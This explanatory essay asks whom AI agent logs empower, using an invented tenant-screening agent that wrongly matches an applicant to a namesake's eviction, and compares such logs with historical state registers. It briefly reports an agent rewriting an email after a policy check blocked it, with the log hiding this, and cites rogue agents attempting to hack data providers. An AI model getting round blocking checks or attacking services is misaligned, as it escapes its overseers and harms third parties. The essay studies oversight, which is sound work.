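# When does logging AI agent behavior empower overseers rather than the people affected?

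## What agent logs record, and who stands on each side of them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or calling software, with little step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests flights, an agent can book one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as usually combining a general-purpose AI model, tools such as a web browser or a memory, and "scaffolding", the code that connects them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents. To qualify, a system had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer. Vendors advertise these products for research, filling in forms and placing orders, and business functions such as sales, customer support and personnel.

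An agent log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, actions, outputs, approvals and sometimes its written reasoning. Agents work fast and mostly unwatched, so the log is often the best evidence of what they did. Lawmakers have begun to require such records, and supporters expect them to protect people whom agents harm. Critics respond that records have often given more power to whoever keeps them. Much of this disagreement comes from what the logs contain.

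### One run of an agent

An agent works in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides into three steps: gather context, take action, and observe the outcome. The model receives the instruction and any other information it has, usually writes out some reasoning, and requests a tool call, such as a database search with particular search terms (the call's "arguments"). The scaffolding runs the search and returns the result to the model, which makes its next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Logging software can write an entry at each of these points.

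In an invented case, a landlord with several hundred flats pays a screening company to check applicants, and the company uses an agent that an AI company built. Joan Miller applies for Flat 6. She has never faced eviction, but another Joan Miller in the same state lost her home in a 2024 court case. A full log of the agent's run might hold the following.

| Time | Entry | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
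| 09:14:02 | Instruction | From the landlord's account: screen the attached application for Flat 6. Decline anyone with an eviction in the past five years or a credit score under 620. |
| 09:14:09 | Tool call | Court-records search. Arguments: "Joan Miller", state. Result: one eviction judgment, 2024, against Joan R. Miller, born 1961. |
| 09:14:15 | Tool call | Credit check. Arguments: name, date of birth (1988), Social Security number. Result: score 671, three unpaid hospital bills. |
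| 09:14:21 | Written reasoning | Name and state match the eviction record. The eviction falls within five years. The landlord's rule requires a decline. |
| 09:14:30 | Action and approval | Proposed action: email a decline to the applicant. The landlord's lettings manager approved it after four seconds. Result: email delivered. |

Anyone who compares the two tool calls can see the mistake, because the two women were born 27 years apart. The last entry shows that the human check was probably cursory.

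The agent is invented, but real screening systems have made the same error. Landlords increasingly use AI to run criminal background checks, assess eviction history and pull credit scores, according to *AI Tenant Screening One pager* (2026) by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition. The coalition's page *AI + Tenant Screening* refers to hundreds of federal lawsuits in which screening systems attached a stranger's records to an applicant. The Lever, a news outlet, described one such applicant, Chris Robinson, aged 75. A screening program gave him a low score because of a littering conviction that belonged to a 33-year-old namesake in Texas, where Robinson had never lived. These cases involve scoring software, which is simpler than an agent, but an agent that searches the same databases can make the same mistake.

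### What a log entry holds, and what it often leaves out

Papers differ on how much an agent log should contain. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines activity logs as records of "certain inputs and outputs" and leaves the level of detail open. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls for a fuller record that includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, outside information such as web pages, the model's reasoning, its actions, the output of each piece of scaffolding, and data such as timestamps and identifiers. These logs are meant to help find the cause of an accident, which may lie in any of those places.

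*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log designed for disputes between organisations. Each entry has eight fields. Five record the action: what the model proposed, the result of any automatic rule check, whether a human approved, what command ran, and what changed as a result. The other three record where the information came from, which version of the code was running, and which other agent, if any, had asked for the work. The log deliberately omits the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be something the model's supplier forbids customers to log. Ezell and colleagues would keep it because it can reveal a false assumption, though they grant that it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action. In Miller's case, losing the reasoning would be tolerable,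 because the arguments and result of the court search are enough to show that it carried no date of birth.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that the logging systems among them commonly record inputs, results and running data such as timing and cost. Fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under.

Industry defaults can record much less. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for software logs. One version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that the entry for a tool call include the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are optional, each with a warning that it may contain sensitive information, and there is no field for human approval. Under the conventions, logging tools should not capture instructions,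 inputs or outputs unless the operator switches that on, because such content is bulky and sensitive. (OpenTelemetry has since moved these fields to a separate repository, so details may have changed.) With those defaults, Miller's log would show that the agent ran a court search and a credit check and that neither produced a software error, but it would not show the mistake.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes logs that cover an action but don't let anyone recover what happened. The paper also shows why adding more entries does not help. Checking a log against a rule can show that the agent complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the matter unsettled. If the rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the matter is always left unsettled. Suppose the landlord promises that a person approves every rejection. A log with no approval field can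 neither confirm nor refute that promise, however long it is.

Missing steps cause similar problems. In an example from the same paper, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a human approves the second version. If the log holds only the sent email, the run looks as if nothing went wrong. Whoever configures the logging therefore decides, before anyone complains, which complaints the log can support.

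### Who sees what by default

Six parties have a stake in Miller's log. The *developer* is the organisation that builds the agent or its underlying model, here the AI company. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the agent or puts it to use, and the *user* gives it instructions. In this example, following Chan and colleagues, the screening company is the deployer and the landlord is the user. A landlord with its own agent would be both. (The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, which would include the landlord.) The court-records database and the credit bureau are *outside services*. A *regulator* enforces housing, consumer or data protection law. Miller is the *affected person*, someone subject to the agent's actions, and she never chose to use it.

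The screening company runs the agent, so it can see every input and output, although Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may decide not to store them. If the company does store them, it becomes the *record holder*, the party that keeps the record and can in practice decide who sees it.

If the AI company's servers run the model, the company may receive much of the same text, but it may not keep it for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for no storage. If Miller complained in the sixth week, the company might already have deleted its copy.

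Each outside service has a record of only its own dealings with the agent. The court-records company knows that someone searched for a Joan Miller, but not that she lost a flat because of the search, so it has no reason to suspect that its data was matched to the wrong person.

What the landlord sees depends on the product. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, ten provided detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without the detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit. For many business products the public documentation did not even make clear whether a customer could inspect individual runs. (Staufer and colleagues worked from documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents, so some products may offer more than this.)

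A regulator sees nothing until it asks or somebody reports a problem. Journalists and researchers have no better access. The public databases of AI incidents draw on news stories and voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases do not contain activity logs.

Miller sees one email and may not learn that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 products, and business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers. Mary Louis, a real applicant, was in a similar position, Fortune (2024) reported. A landlord's management company turned her down based on a score from SafeRent, a screening firm. She sent references from two landlords showing 16 years of rent paid on time or early. The company replied that it did "not accept appeals" and could not override the result. Louis and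 other applicants sued, and SafeRent settled for $2.275 million.

Four of these six parties can be *overseers*, meaning anyone with authority to monitor or correct an agent. The AI company can change the model, the screening company can change the search, the landlord can overrule a rejection, and the regulator can penalise any of the other three. They want different things from a log, so the claim that logging "helps oversight" means little unless we know which overseer it refers to.

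### Exposing the agent and exposing people

Miller's log records the agent's conduct, including a careless search, a wrong match and a hasty approval, but it also reveals information about several people. It contains Miller's hospital bills, which played no part in the decision, and the eviction of the other Joan Miller, who did not apply for anything. It also shows that the lettings manager took four seconds, which may interest her employer.

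In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish visibility *over* organisations, which reveals how a company runs its systems, from visibility *through* organisations, which reveals the outsiders those systems touch. Employees don't fit neatly into either category, because looking into a company usually means watching its staff. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners who worked with algorithmic systems, and 47% said the records' purposes included monitoring or improving staff performance. While 41% said their organisations recorded information about users, 9% said they recorded information about other people affected by the system's outcomes. The respondents came from an online panel and worked with algorithms of every kind, so the survey is evidence that these uses exist, but not of how common they are among agents. The 9% figure must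 be far higher for agents used only to assess strangers.

The same log usually exposes both the agent's errors and people's personal data, because an agent's inputs so often consist of that data. Miller's date of birth, set beside the other woman's, proves that the agent erred, so deleting the dates to protect the two women would also remove the proof. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log is an attractive target for attackers because it may hold the full task, the intermediate reasoning and the personal data that the agent retrieved. OpenTelemetry's conventions partly address this by letting the operator store the content apart from the list of events, with separate access rules. An engineer can then check that the agent is running without reading about hospital bills, but whoever investigates Miller's rejection still needs both the events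 and the content.

The same mixture can be harmless when the person it describes has control over the log. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) presents an agent that adjusts a person's phone reminders to improve their sleep. Each run leaves a log of the period of behaviour it examined, the patterns it found, its decision on each reminder and the reasons. These details are intimate, but one of the system's designers was the test subject, so the person whose habits filled the log could also read it and change what the agent recorded. Miller's log is not obviously more revealing, but she has no access to it and no say in it.

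### The question to ask of any log

The question for any given log is whose ability to act it increases, and at whose expense. The screening company can use the log to repair its search or prepare its defence against a lawsuit, and the landlord can use it to discipline the lettings manager. Miller could use it to show that the eviction was not hers and ask for a new decision, perhaps while the flat was still empty. Some of these gains are compatible, since repairing the search also protects the next applicant with a common name and does little harm to anyone. But the parties' interests conflict when, for example, the company's lawyers study a log that Miller has never seen.

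A regulator's gain may not be a gain for the public or for Miller, though people readily assume it is. If the regulator reads the log and orders the company to show rejected applicants which records it matched to them, Miller can use the result. But if the regulator fines the company eighteen months later, future applicants may benefit, while Miller will long since have had to live somewhere else. Robinson did get his record corrected, but according to the lawsuit that The Lever reported, he still lost the apartment and the application fee. Worse, an authority that can search logs for wrongful rejections can also search them for other things, and Chan and colleagues themselves warn that governments or deployers could use such information for unjustified surveillance.

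There are three competing views on whom agent logs usually empower. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues argue that society cannot manage the risks of agents without *visibility*, their word for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and that overseers who have it can protect everyone else. A more suspicious view is that records mainly strengthen whoever keeps them. It draws on the political scientist James C. Scott, who used *legibility* for the work of making people and places simple and standard enough to administer from a distance. The third view is that a record favours whichever side has the means to act on it. Chan and colleagues partly concede this in their paper's summary, where they call information alone insufficient for reducing risks.

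## The case that logs let overseers protect everyone else

Chan and colleagues warn that an agent may act with nobody watching, and can take several consequential actions before anyone notices the first. Its user may also lack the expertise to tell that something has gone wrong. Testing before release is of limited help, because users and deployers later retrain the system, connect it to new tools and give it instructions that the developer never tried. Overseers therefore need information about agents in actual use.

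Chan and colleagues compare logging AI agents to older forms of oversight. Employers supervise their staff, shareholders receive audited accounts and can sometimes dismiss the managers, and citizens can request government records and vote accordingly. All this costs money and can intrude on privacy, but Chan and colleagues think no one can govern agents without something similar.

In 2023, OpenAI published a related case in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let the agent spend money, and the airline could have insisted on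 human consent. Each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it.

### Identifiers, monitors and logs

Chan and colleagues propose three measures. An *agent identifier* marks an agent's output to show that an agent, or a particular agent, produced it. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a website. It can also point to an "agent card" that lists details such as the underlying model, its test results, the agent's goals and the companies behind it. *Real-time monitoring* is software that checks an agent's actions as they happen and can flag or block them. It doesn't need to store a record of those actions, just as a messaging app can delete abuse without keeping anyone's chats. *Activity logs* are stored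 records of what an agent did.

If the rejection email had carried an identifier, Joan Miller would have known that an agent was involved, and perhaps whose it was. A monitor might have blocked the email, but only if somebody had already written a rule against matching people to court judgments by name alone. Chan and colleagues think monitoring suits clear rules and limits, because the software has to decide on the spot. With a log, someone could find the error afterwards even if nobody had foreseen it, which is a good reason to want one even where monitoring works well.

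Chan and colleagues offer these measures as options for further study and do not call for immediate mandates. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) is less tentative. Kolt, a law professor who also co-wrote *Visibility into AI Agents*, starts from the principal-agent problem in economics: someone who delegates a task (the "principal") usually knows less about how it is going than whoever carries it out. Visibility narrows that gap and helps people identify problems, intervene, and check whether the rules are working. Kolt adds that AI agents have an advantage over human ones because a developer can design an agent to record its actions automatically, while an employee has to write up what she did and may leave things out.

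Lawmakers and standards bodies have since taken up the idea. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically, partly so that the records can reveal risks and help companies monitor their products after sale. TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, wants operators of large AI models to keep logs of system and user activity. The goal is usually called *auditability*, which means that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and check what an agent did. Typically, developers build the logging, deployers store and guard the records, and users get a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Miller is none of these, so any protection she gets has to come through one of them or through a regulator.

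### How a record could protect people

Supporters argue that logs let overseers trace an action to someone responsible, reconstruct what happened, deter misconduct, and find patterns that no single victim can see.

Chan and colleagues illustrate tracing with an agent that runs financial scams and is reported to a regulator by third parties. If the transactions carry the agent's identifier, the regulator can match it to an agent card, which names the deployer, and can then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. At present, tracing would often fail for lack of an identifier. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 products they studied publish stable details that let a website recognise the agent, while six present themselves much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Miller at least knows which landlord turned her down, but she can't tell which of the companies behind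 the landlord made the mistake.

That requires reconstructing what happened. An investigator starts from the harmful action, works back through the log to the earliest step that went wrong, and asks who controlled that step. Miller's log leads back from the email to the four-second approval, the written reasoning, and finally a court search with no date of birth. If the screening company's software had no field for one, the screening company is at fault. If the field was there and the model left it empty, the AI company may share the blame. Shavit and colleagues warn that a model questioned later is likely to invent an explanation, so the investigator needs a record made at the time. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may start other agents, whose logs the investigator will also need. They also note that some harms surface long after the agent has stopped running, so someone has to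 keep the logs until then.

Logging can also deter harm, which makes an investigation unnecessary. Shavit and colleagues suggest that people will be less inclined to misuse an agent if they expect others to trace the harm back to them. Logging could deter carelessness in the same way. Suppose a wrongful rejection would cost the screening company $10,000 in damages, but only one in a thousand is discovered. The expected cost is $10 per wrongful rejection, which may well be less than the cost of a better search. If logging raised the chance of discovery to one in twenty, the expected cost would be $500. But logging raises that chance only if someone outside the company is likely to read the log. The threat of punishment also works only on people and companies. Kolt notes that an agent does not by default value money or freedom, so a fine or a prison sentence would not deter it. Shavit and colleagues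 also acknowledge that some victims cannot identify the agent involved, for instance when it helps a hacker develop an attack.

Overseers can help most by finding patterns. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates, hires them and analyses how they perform. Any bias in the agent may be hard to detect and may become entrenched, and its worst effects may be visible only to someone looking across many companies.

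The same goes for tenants. Suppose the screening company handled 50,000 applications last year and its agent proposed 400 rejections because of an eviction record. Miller knows only about her own, which may look to her like bad luck. A regulator with all the logs can find those 400, compare each applicant's date of birth with the one in the court record, and count the mismatches. If there are 90, the regulator knows that the search is defective and has the names of 89 other people who may have lost a flat because of it. If most of the 90 have surnames that are much more common in one ethnic group, there may also be a discrimination case, though the log probably doesn't record ethnicity and the regulator would have to get that information elsewhere.

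Logs from several companies together would show more. Shavit and colleagues worry about "correlated failures", in which many agents go wrong in the same way because their developers used similar models or data. The worry is realistic because almost all the products Staufer and colleagues examined depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. If three screening companies built agents on a model that tends to search by name alone, Miller could lose three flats in a row, and each company's records would show only one unremarkable rejection.

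*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs months of agent activity, including attempted hacks of three public data providers, from traces on a web security service. It links at least some of this activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. The investigators had no authority over the agents, but they could see records of activity against many targets in one place. This suggests that the mechanism depends less on having an official overseer than on who can see the combined records.

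### How little developers disclose

Developers are not volunteering much information about their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information, from release date to safety tests, about each of their 30 products as it stood on 31 December 2025. Seven of the team searched public documents, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about one in six. Gaps were much more common in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries were blank. Business products, the kind that a screening company might buy, lacked 66% of this information, compared with 44% for chat products.

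For 25 of the 30 products, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* classifies 13 products as having frontier levels of autonomy and reports that only four of those came with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to its underlying model. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

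A blank entry means only that the researchers found nothing in public, so the company may still test its agent thoroughly and keep excellent logs. A company could also fill in all 45 entries without showing a log to anyone. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that lawmakers may need to require more. Kolt is one of them, so this evidence comes from the supporters' own side. The counts support their conclusion, but they don't show whether the information would help Miller once a regulator had it.

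### Whether the overseer will act for the people affected

The argument so far has assumed that whoever reads the log will want to help the person the agent affects, but this is not guaranteed. In the comparisons that Chan and colleagues draw, employers, shareholders and citizens are all watching someone who is supposed to work for them, and they have some means of removing a person who does the job badly. The agent in Miller's case works for the landlord, who is the principal in Kolt's sense. Miller is a third party and has no such means of removing it.

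The landlord's interests overlap only partly with hers. If the agent approves a tenant who stops paying, the landlord may lose months of rent. If it rejects a good tenant, the landlord lets the flat to the next applicant and loses almost nothing. A landlord who reviews the logs therefore has more reason to look for mistaken approvals than for mistaken rejections, and may respond by tightening the rules, which would lead to more cases like Miller's. The screening company wants to keep the landlord as a customer. So better visibility could leave applicants worse off even if every overseer responded sensibly to the logs.

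In other cases, overseers and the people affected have the same interests. If a bank has to refund customers whom an agent has defrauded, it wants to catch the agent as much as they do. Liability law can create the same incentive, since a screening company that pays for wrongful rejections has a reason to look for them. Kolt pairs visibility with liability for a similar reason, and concedes that monitoring identifies problems without penalising or preventing them. Kolt also objects to building agents that serve their users single-mindedly, because this may harm third parties. The more careful position is therefore that logs let overseers protect other people when something else gives the overseers a reason to.

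### What supporters concede, and their reply

Some of the best objections to logging come from its supporters. Chan and colleagues point out that as agents take over more of what people do, information about agents becomes information about their users. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because much of their activity passes through a deployer. Shavit and colleagues call monitoring a "double-edged sword" that could push users to censor themselves and become a tool of central control, especially for authoritarian governments.

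Chan and colleagues would respond by collecting less data where the risk is low and restricting access to the rest. An official might see only statistics, or records without names, and would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator, before opening an identifiable person's log. They also raise the possibility of data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. A trust would help the landlord more than Miller. She is not a user, so unless the trust included people like her, she would have no say in how others used the record of her hospital bills.

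Chan and colleagues also worry about concentrated power. Some people will run agents on their own or rented computers, where no deployer can see them. Cloud companies could watch for large deployments, but so few companies dominate the market that Chan and colleagues liken this to monitoring much of society. Websites could block agents that lack an approved identifier, but that would push users towards certified deployers, who might log far more than they need and take little notice of complaints. They suggest exploring voluntary standards and giving priority to business uses and high-risk tools.

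Chan and colleagues concede in their conclusion that even with a full understanding of what agents have done, the people harmed "may not have the power to intervene and reduce risks." They hope future work will give the public more influence over AI, but they don't explain how a person in Miller's position would get it.

Supporters can reply that nobody can put anything right without records, and Kolt says that a principal who lacks a detailed record of misconduct cannot take remedial action. As a general claim, this seems too strong. Miller could show that the eviction was not hers with proof of her date of birth and a copy of the court judgment, if somebody told her that the eviction was the reason she was rejected, which takes one sentence from the log. A law could also make the company justify each rejection, so that a missing record would count against the company rather than her.

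The reply is more convincing about things Miller can't do from outside, such as showing which company made the mistake or finding the other 89 applicants. Even if the screening company keeps a log that Miller can't see, a court or a new law may later give her access to it, which would be impossible if the company had never made one. Until she gets access, however, the screening company holds the log and can use it for its own purposes.

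## The case from state-building that records strengthen whoever holds them

Governments kept records on people who could not read them long before AI agents existed, and historians have studied who benefited. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes the premodern state as partly blind. Its officials had little idea how many subjects the king had, where they lived, what land they farmed or how much it yielded. As a result, they taxed clumsily and relied on nobles and clergy who had reasons to mislead them.

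Later states overcame this with projects that look unrelated: standard weights and measures, permanent surnames, censuses, land surveys and a single official language. Each replaced a practice that made sense to the people who lived with it with a category that a clerk in the capital could record, count and compare. This legibility made taxation, conscription and policing much easier, as well as vaccination and poor relief. The records covered only what interested officials. Scott compares them to abridged maps, except that a state can force the country to resemble the map.

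The introduction of surnames in the Philippines shows how directly records could be tied to revenue. Most Filipinos had no family name in 1849, when the Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, ordered them to take one from an official catalogue. Each town received a few pages, in alphabetical order, and in some regions whole towns still have surnames that start with the same letter. Clavería wanted a register of everyone's age, occupation, taxes and labour duties, which might cost 20,000 pesos to compile but was forecast to bring in 100,000 or 200,000 pesos a year. He forbade officials and priests to accept any document that used another name. The plan partly backfired because clerks rarely recorded people's previous names, so the government lost track of who had owned property and paid tax under them.

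### One field, before and after the survey

The clearest case is the *cadastral map*, which surveys every plot of land and is tied to a register of who owes tax on it. To show what such a map leaves out, Scott imagines a village based on real customs in Southeast Asia. Families may use cropland during the main growing season, and every seven years the village redistributes it by each family's size and number of able-bodied adults. After the harvest, anyone may graze animals there. Fruit on a tree belongs to the family that planted it, wherever the tree now stands, but anyone may pick up and keep fallen fruit. If a storm fells the tree, the family keeps the trunk, the neighbours take the branches, and a poorer villager may carry off the leaves and twigs.

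Suppose a surveyor measures one field in this village, draws its boundary and numbers it 14. Beside the number, a clerk writes the name of the man farming it this year and the tax he owes. Even if every word is accurate, once the courts treat the register as proof of ownership, that man can fence the field or sell it. The next sharing-out never happens. And because the register had no column for grazing rights, a widow who used to graze two goats on the stubble is now trespassing, although nobody decided to take away her right.

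The villagers had no use for the map, since they all knew who farmed what. It was useful to people who didn't know, such as tax officials, land speculators and owners who lived elsewhere. In 1607 the English surveyor John Norden was already selling maps to lords on the promise that they could inspect an estate from a chair.

Under colonial rule the gains could be enormous. British land reform in India made the people who paid the land tax full owners, and millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost customary rights to the land. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks and interpreters who understood the French paperwork sometimes became landlords of whole villages, whose inhabitants thought they had cleared common land that was free to take. Scott grants that such go-betweens could also help their neighbours navigate the new rules. People who stood to lose from surveys often resisted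 them. In 1679 the French aristocracy and clergy blocked a national survey that threatened their tax privileges. Surveys generally came earlier where the state was strong and society poorly organised, and conquered colonies often had one before the country that ruled them.

The surveyors also discarded useful knowledge. In the Russian village of Novoselok, a household might farm ten or fifteen scattered strips, which gave it a share of every kind of soil and spread the risk of a bad harvest. Reformers before the First World War saw this as a muddle and wanted each family on a single farm. Elsewhere in Russia, some peasants registered the change on paper and went on farming their strips. During the war, officials didn't know who really had what, so they requisitioned enough from some farmers to ruin them, while others managed to hoard. The state gained little control from a register that nobody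 could enforce, but it could still do a lot of damage.

A randomised trial in Liberia shows the same dependence on enforcement. In *Becoming Legible to the State*, Okunogbe used a newly digitised property database to vary the tax notices sent to owners. Adding the owner's name and a photograph of the property raised the share who paid from 2% to almost 10%, but only when the notice also stated the penalties for not paying. The tax authority was the first to gain from this digital land record. Owners would also gain if the government spent the money on things they needed, but a higher payment rate doesn't show that it did.

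### Registers in the hands of persecutors

Taxation is a mild use of such records. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) list ten cases in which officials used population data in serious human rights abuses, or tried to collect data that they could easily have used for such abuses. In 1938 the head of the Dutch statistics office reported on a new register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and benefit town halls and social researchers. By early 1941, under German occupation, his successor at the registration office had adapted it into special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers and the matching identity cards helped the occupiers find people and deport them to the death camps.

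In the Netherlands 73% of Jews died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. These figures alone prove little, because the occupation differed between the three countries in other ways. A comparison within the Netherlands is more telling. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration. (People who had already fled the Nazis once may also have been quicker to hide.)

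Scott reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, with one dot for every ten Jews. He notes that officials could in principle have used it to deliver food. He doesn't believe records cause atrocities by themselves. In his account, the worst disasters of state planning also required planners with boundless faith in their designs, a government willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. But good records let such a government act quickly and precisely.

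Legal safeguards may fail just when people need them. US law required the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. In 2001, Seltzer and Anderson could show that the Bureau had given the military block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans for the internment programme, but they had no proof that it had released names. They later found proof, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. In August 1943, the Treasury Secretary asked for the name and location of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C. area, and the Bureau delivered them within seven days. This was legal at the time, and it is still unclear whether the Secret Service then watched anyone on the list.

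In the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials in Rwanda used a population register to fix people as Hutu or Tutsi, categories that had been fairly loose. The system was still running in April 1994, and the organisers of the genocide used it to plan and carry out killings, though Seltzer and Anderson say nobody has yet worked out its role in detail.

The surest protection is not to collect the dangerous fact at all. After the war the Dutch removed religion from both the census and the population register. But Seltzer and Anderson note that advocates for some vulnerable groups in Britain and the United States want more detailed data on ethnicity, because it helps to justify programmes that redress discrimination. Leaving ethnicity out of the screening agent's log would likewise protect applicants from anyone who might search for it, but a regulator who suspected the agent of turning away one ethnic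 group would find the discrimination harder to prove.

### Objections to Scott

Scott denies that he romanticises village life or opposes the state altogether, two charges he expected from critics. His own book contains the best evidence against a romantic view. In France before the Revolution, a lord who could not openly raise the customary rent could enlarge the basket he collected grain in. The historian Witold Kula, on whom Scott relies, estimated that the bushel used for the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Confusing local measures may have frustrated the king's officials, but they also helped landlords cheat peasants. In the lists of grievances that preceded the Revolution, commoners consistently asked for equal measures, while the clergy and nobility did not raise the matter.

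Uniform measures made France easier to tax from Paris, but they also gave peasants a standard they could use to dispute their landlords' demands. Whether legibility helps the weak depends partly on whom they most need protection from. Scott accepts that uniform measures were part of a larger emancipation, though his book is mainly about projects that went wrong.

The historians Breckenridge and Szreter (2012) raise a broader objection in *Registration and Recognition*, which collects studies from Asia, Europe and the Americas to challenge the usual view that registration is coercive and that modern European states invented it. They suggest that registration has many neglected benefits for individuals, and that modern states have frequently tried to restrict it or avoid responsibility for it. This reluctance would be hard to explain if registers served only rulers.

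England is the leading example. In a Gresham College lecture, Szreter (2013) links the parish registers of births, deaths and marriages begun under Henry VIII to Elizabeth I's Poor Laws, which created a universal system of social security. According to an article on the historians' website History & Policy (2013), the registers were probably in part a scheme to weaken the property rights of religious nonconformists. Yet they grew into a legal record that all subjects could use, including to secure their right to parish relief.

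That right had limits. In *Technologies of Identification Under the Old Poor Law*, Hindle asks how established residents felt about paying to support people they considered strangers, an awkward question in the seventeenth century. Records that prove who belongs to a parish can also help it turn others away.

Having no record can be worse than being recorded. Szreter argues in *The right of registration* that many of the world's poorest people are anonymous to their own governments and so struggle to exercise rights that almost every state has formally recognised. But registration does not automatically bring rights. Szreter and Breckenridge find it curious that the modern history of registration has no direct link to the rise of international human rights.

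Tanzania offers a rare chance to measure how registration affects people. In 1966 the government made birth registration compulsory in the main towns, which had about 5% of the population but a much larger share of the country's taxable wealth. The 2012 census allows a comparison of people born within ten years of the change, in those towns and in the surrounding districts. The reform raised the chance of having a birth certificate by about six percentage points, in a population where only 13% had one. Among people who registered because of the reform, a certificate greatly increased the chance of reaching secondary school or university and made a pension more likely. It made no difference to primary schooling, where officials had much less control over admission. It also made people more likely to pay tax to the central government, though this estimate comes from a smaller survey and is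 less precise. All these results assume that no other change affected only the towns at the same time.

The benefits went mainly to families who were already doing well. People who registered because of the reform were 13% more likely than the population as a whole to have parents with primary education, and three times as likely to have parents with university education. Fewer people registered where taxes were high. Tanzanians evidently understood that registering could lead to taxation. Around the 1965 election, the vice president had to declare publicly that registering to vote would not, and many people seem not to have believed him.

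This evidence supports part of Scott's argument, since registration did expose people to tax, but it doesn't fit the idea that they were passive. Families weighed what the state would take against what it would give, and many refused to register. The poorest had the least reason to register, because a certificate mostly helped with opportunities they were unlikely to get.

### When a record helps the person it describes

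The same register can be used for relief or for persecution. The difference must depend largely on whether the people listed can see their entries, have them corrected, and use them to make an authority do something it doesn't want to do.

In fourteenth-century England, tax clerks invented second names for people who had none, and many of those people probably never knew what the clerks had written. By contrast, a Tanzanian with a birth certificate has her own copy of the record and can show it to a school without asking the registry's permission.

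Correction matters most when the error hurts the person described. Scott observes that a medieval taxpayer might have preferred to stay anonymous, but once he had to pay, he wanted the tax roll to identify him accurately so he would not pay twice. Joan Miller has the same interest in accuracy, since a more exact record would have distinguished her from her namesake. The simple lesson a reader might take from Scott, that people are safer when institutions know less about them, does not fit her case.

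Being able to rely on a record against an authority matters more than being able to see or correct it, and it requires someone besides the record holder to enforce the claim. A Dutch Jew in 1941 carried an identity card and could read it, but an accurate entry only made her easier to find. The card gave her no rights that the occupiers had to respect, and no court would protect her. An English pauper, by contrast, could use proof of belonging to a parish to demand relief that other parishioners had to pay for.

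It also helps if people can stay out of the record, as some refugees in the Netherlands and most Tanzanians did. Miller could refuse a background check, but then she would probably not get the flat.

### How far the comparison fits agent logs

The screening company is much like the state in Scott's account. It chooses which facts to record, and it can look across 50,000 applications while each applicant sees one email. Scott extends the argument to factories and private bureaucracies, and says that companies simplify the world as much as states do, as long as simplifying is profitable. The landlords' references that Mary Louis offered without success were the kind of local knowledge that surveyors ignored.

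Records also outlast the purpose they were made for. The Dutch register was meant to simplify municipal administration, and a log that the screening company keeps to investigate accidents could later interest a debt collector or an immigration office. Few agent logs could do as much harm as the Dutch register, and the screening company has no police force. But Seltzer and Anderson found that bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal did more than ideology to draw twentieth-century statisticians into abuses, and such opportunism and zeal are common in private companies too.

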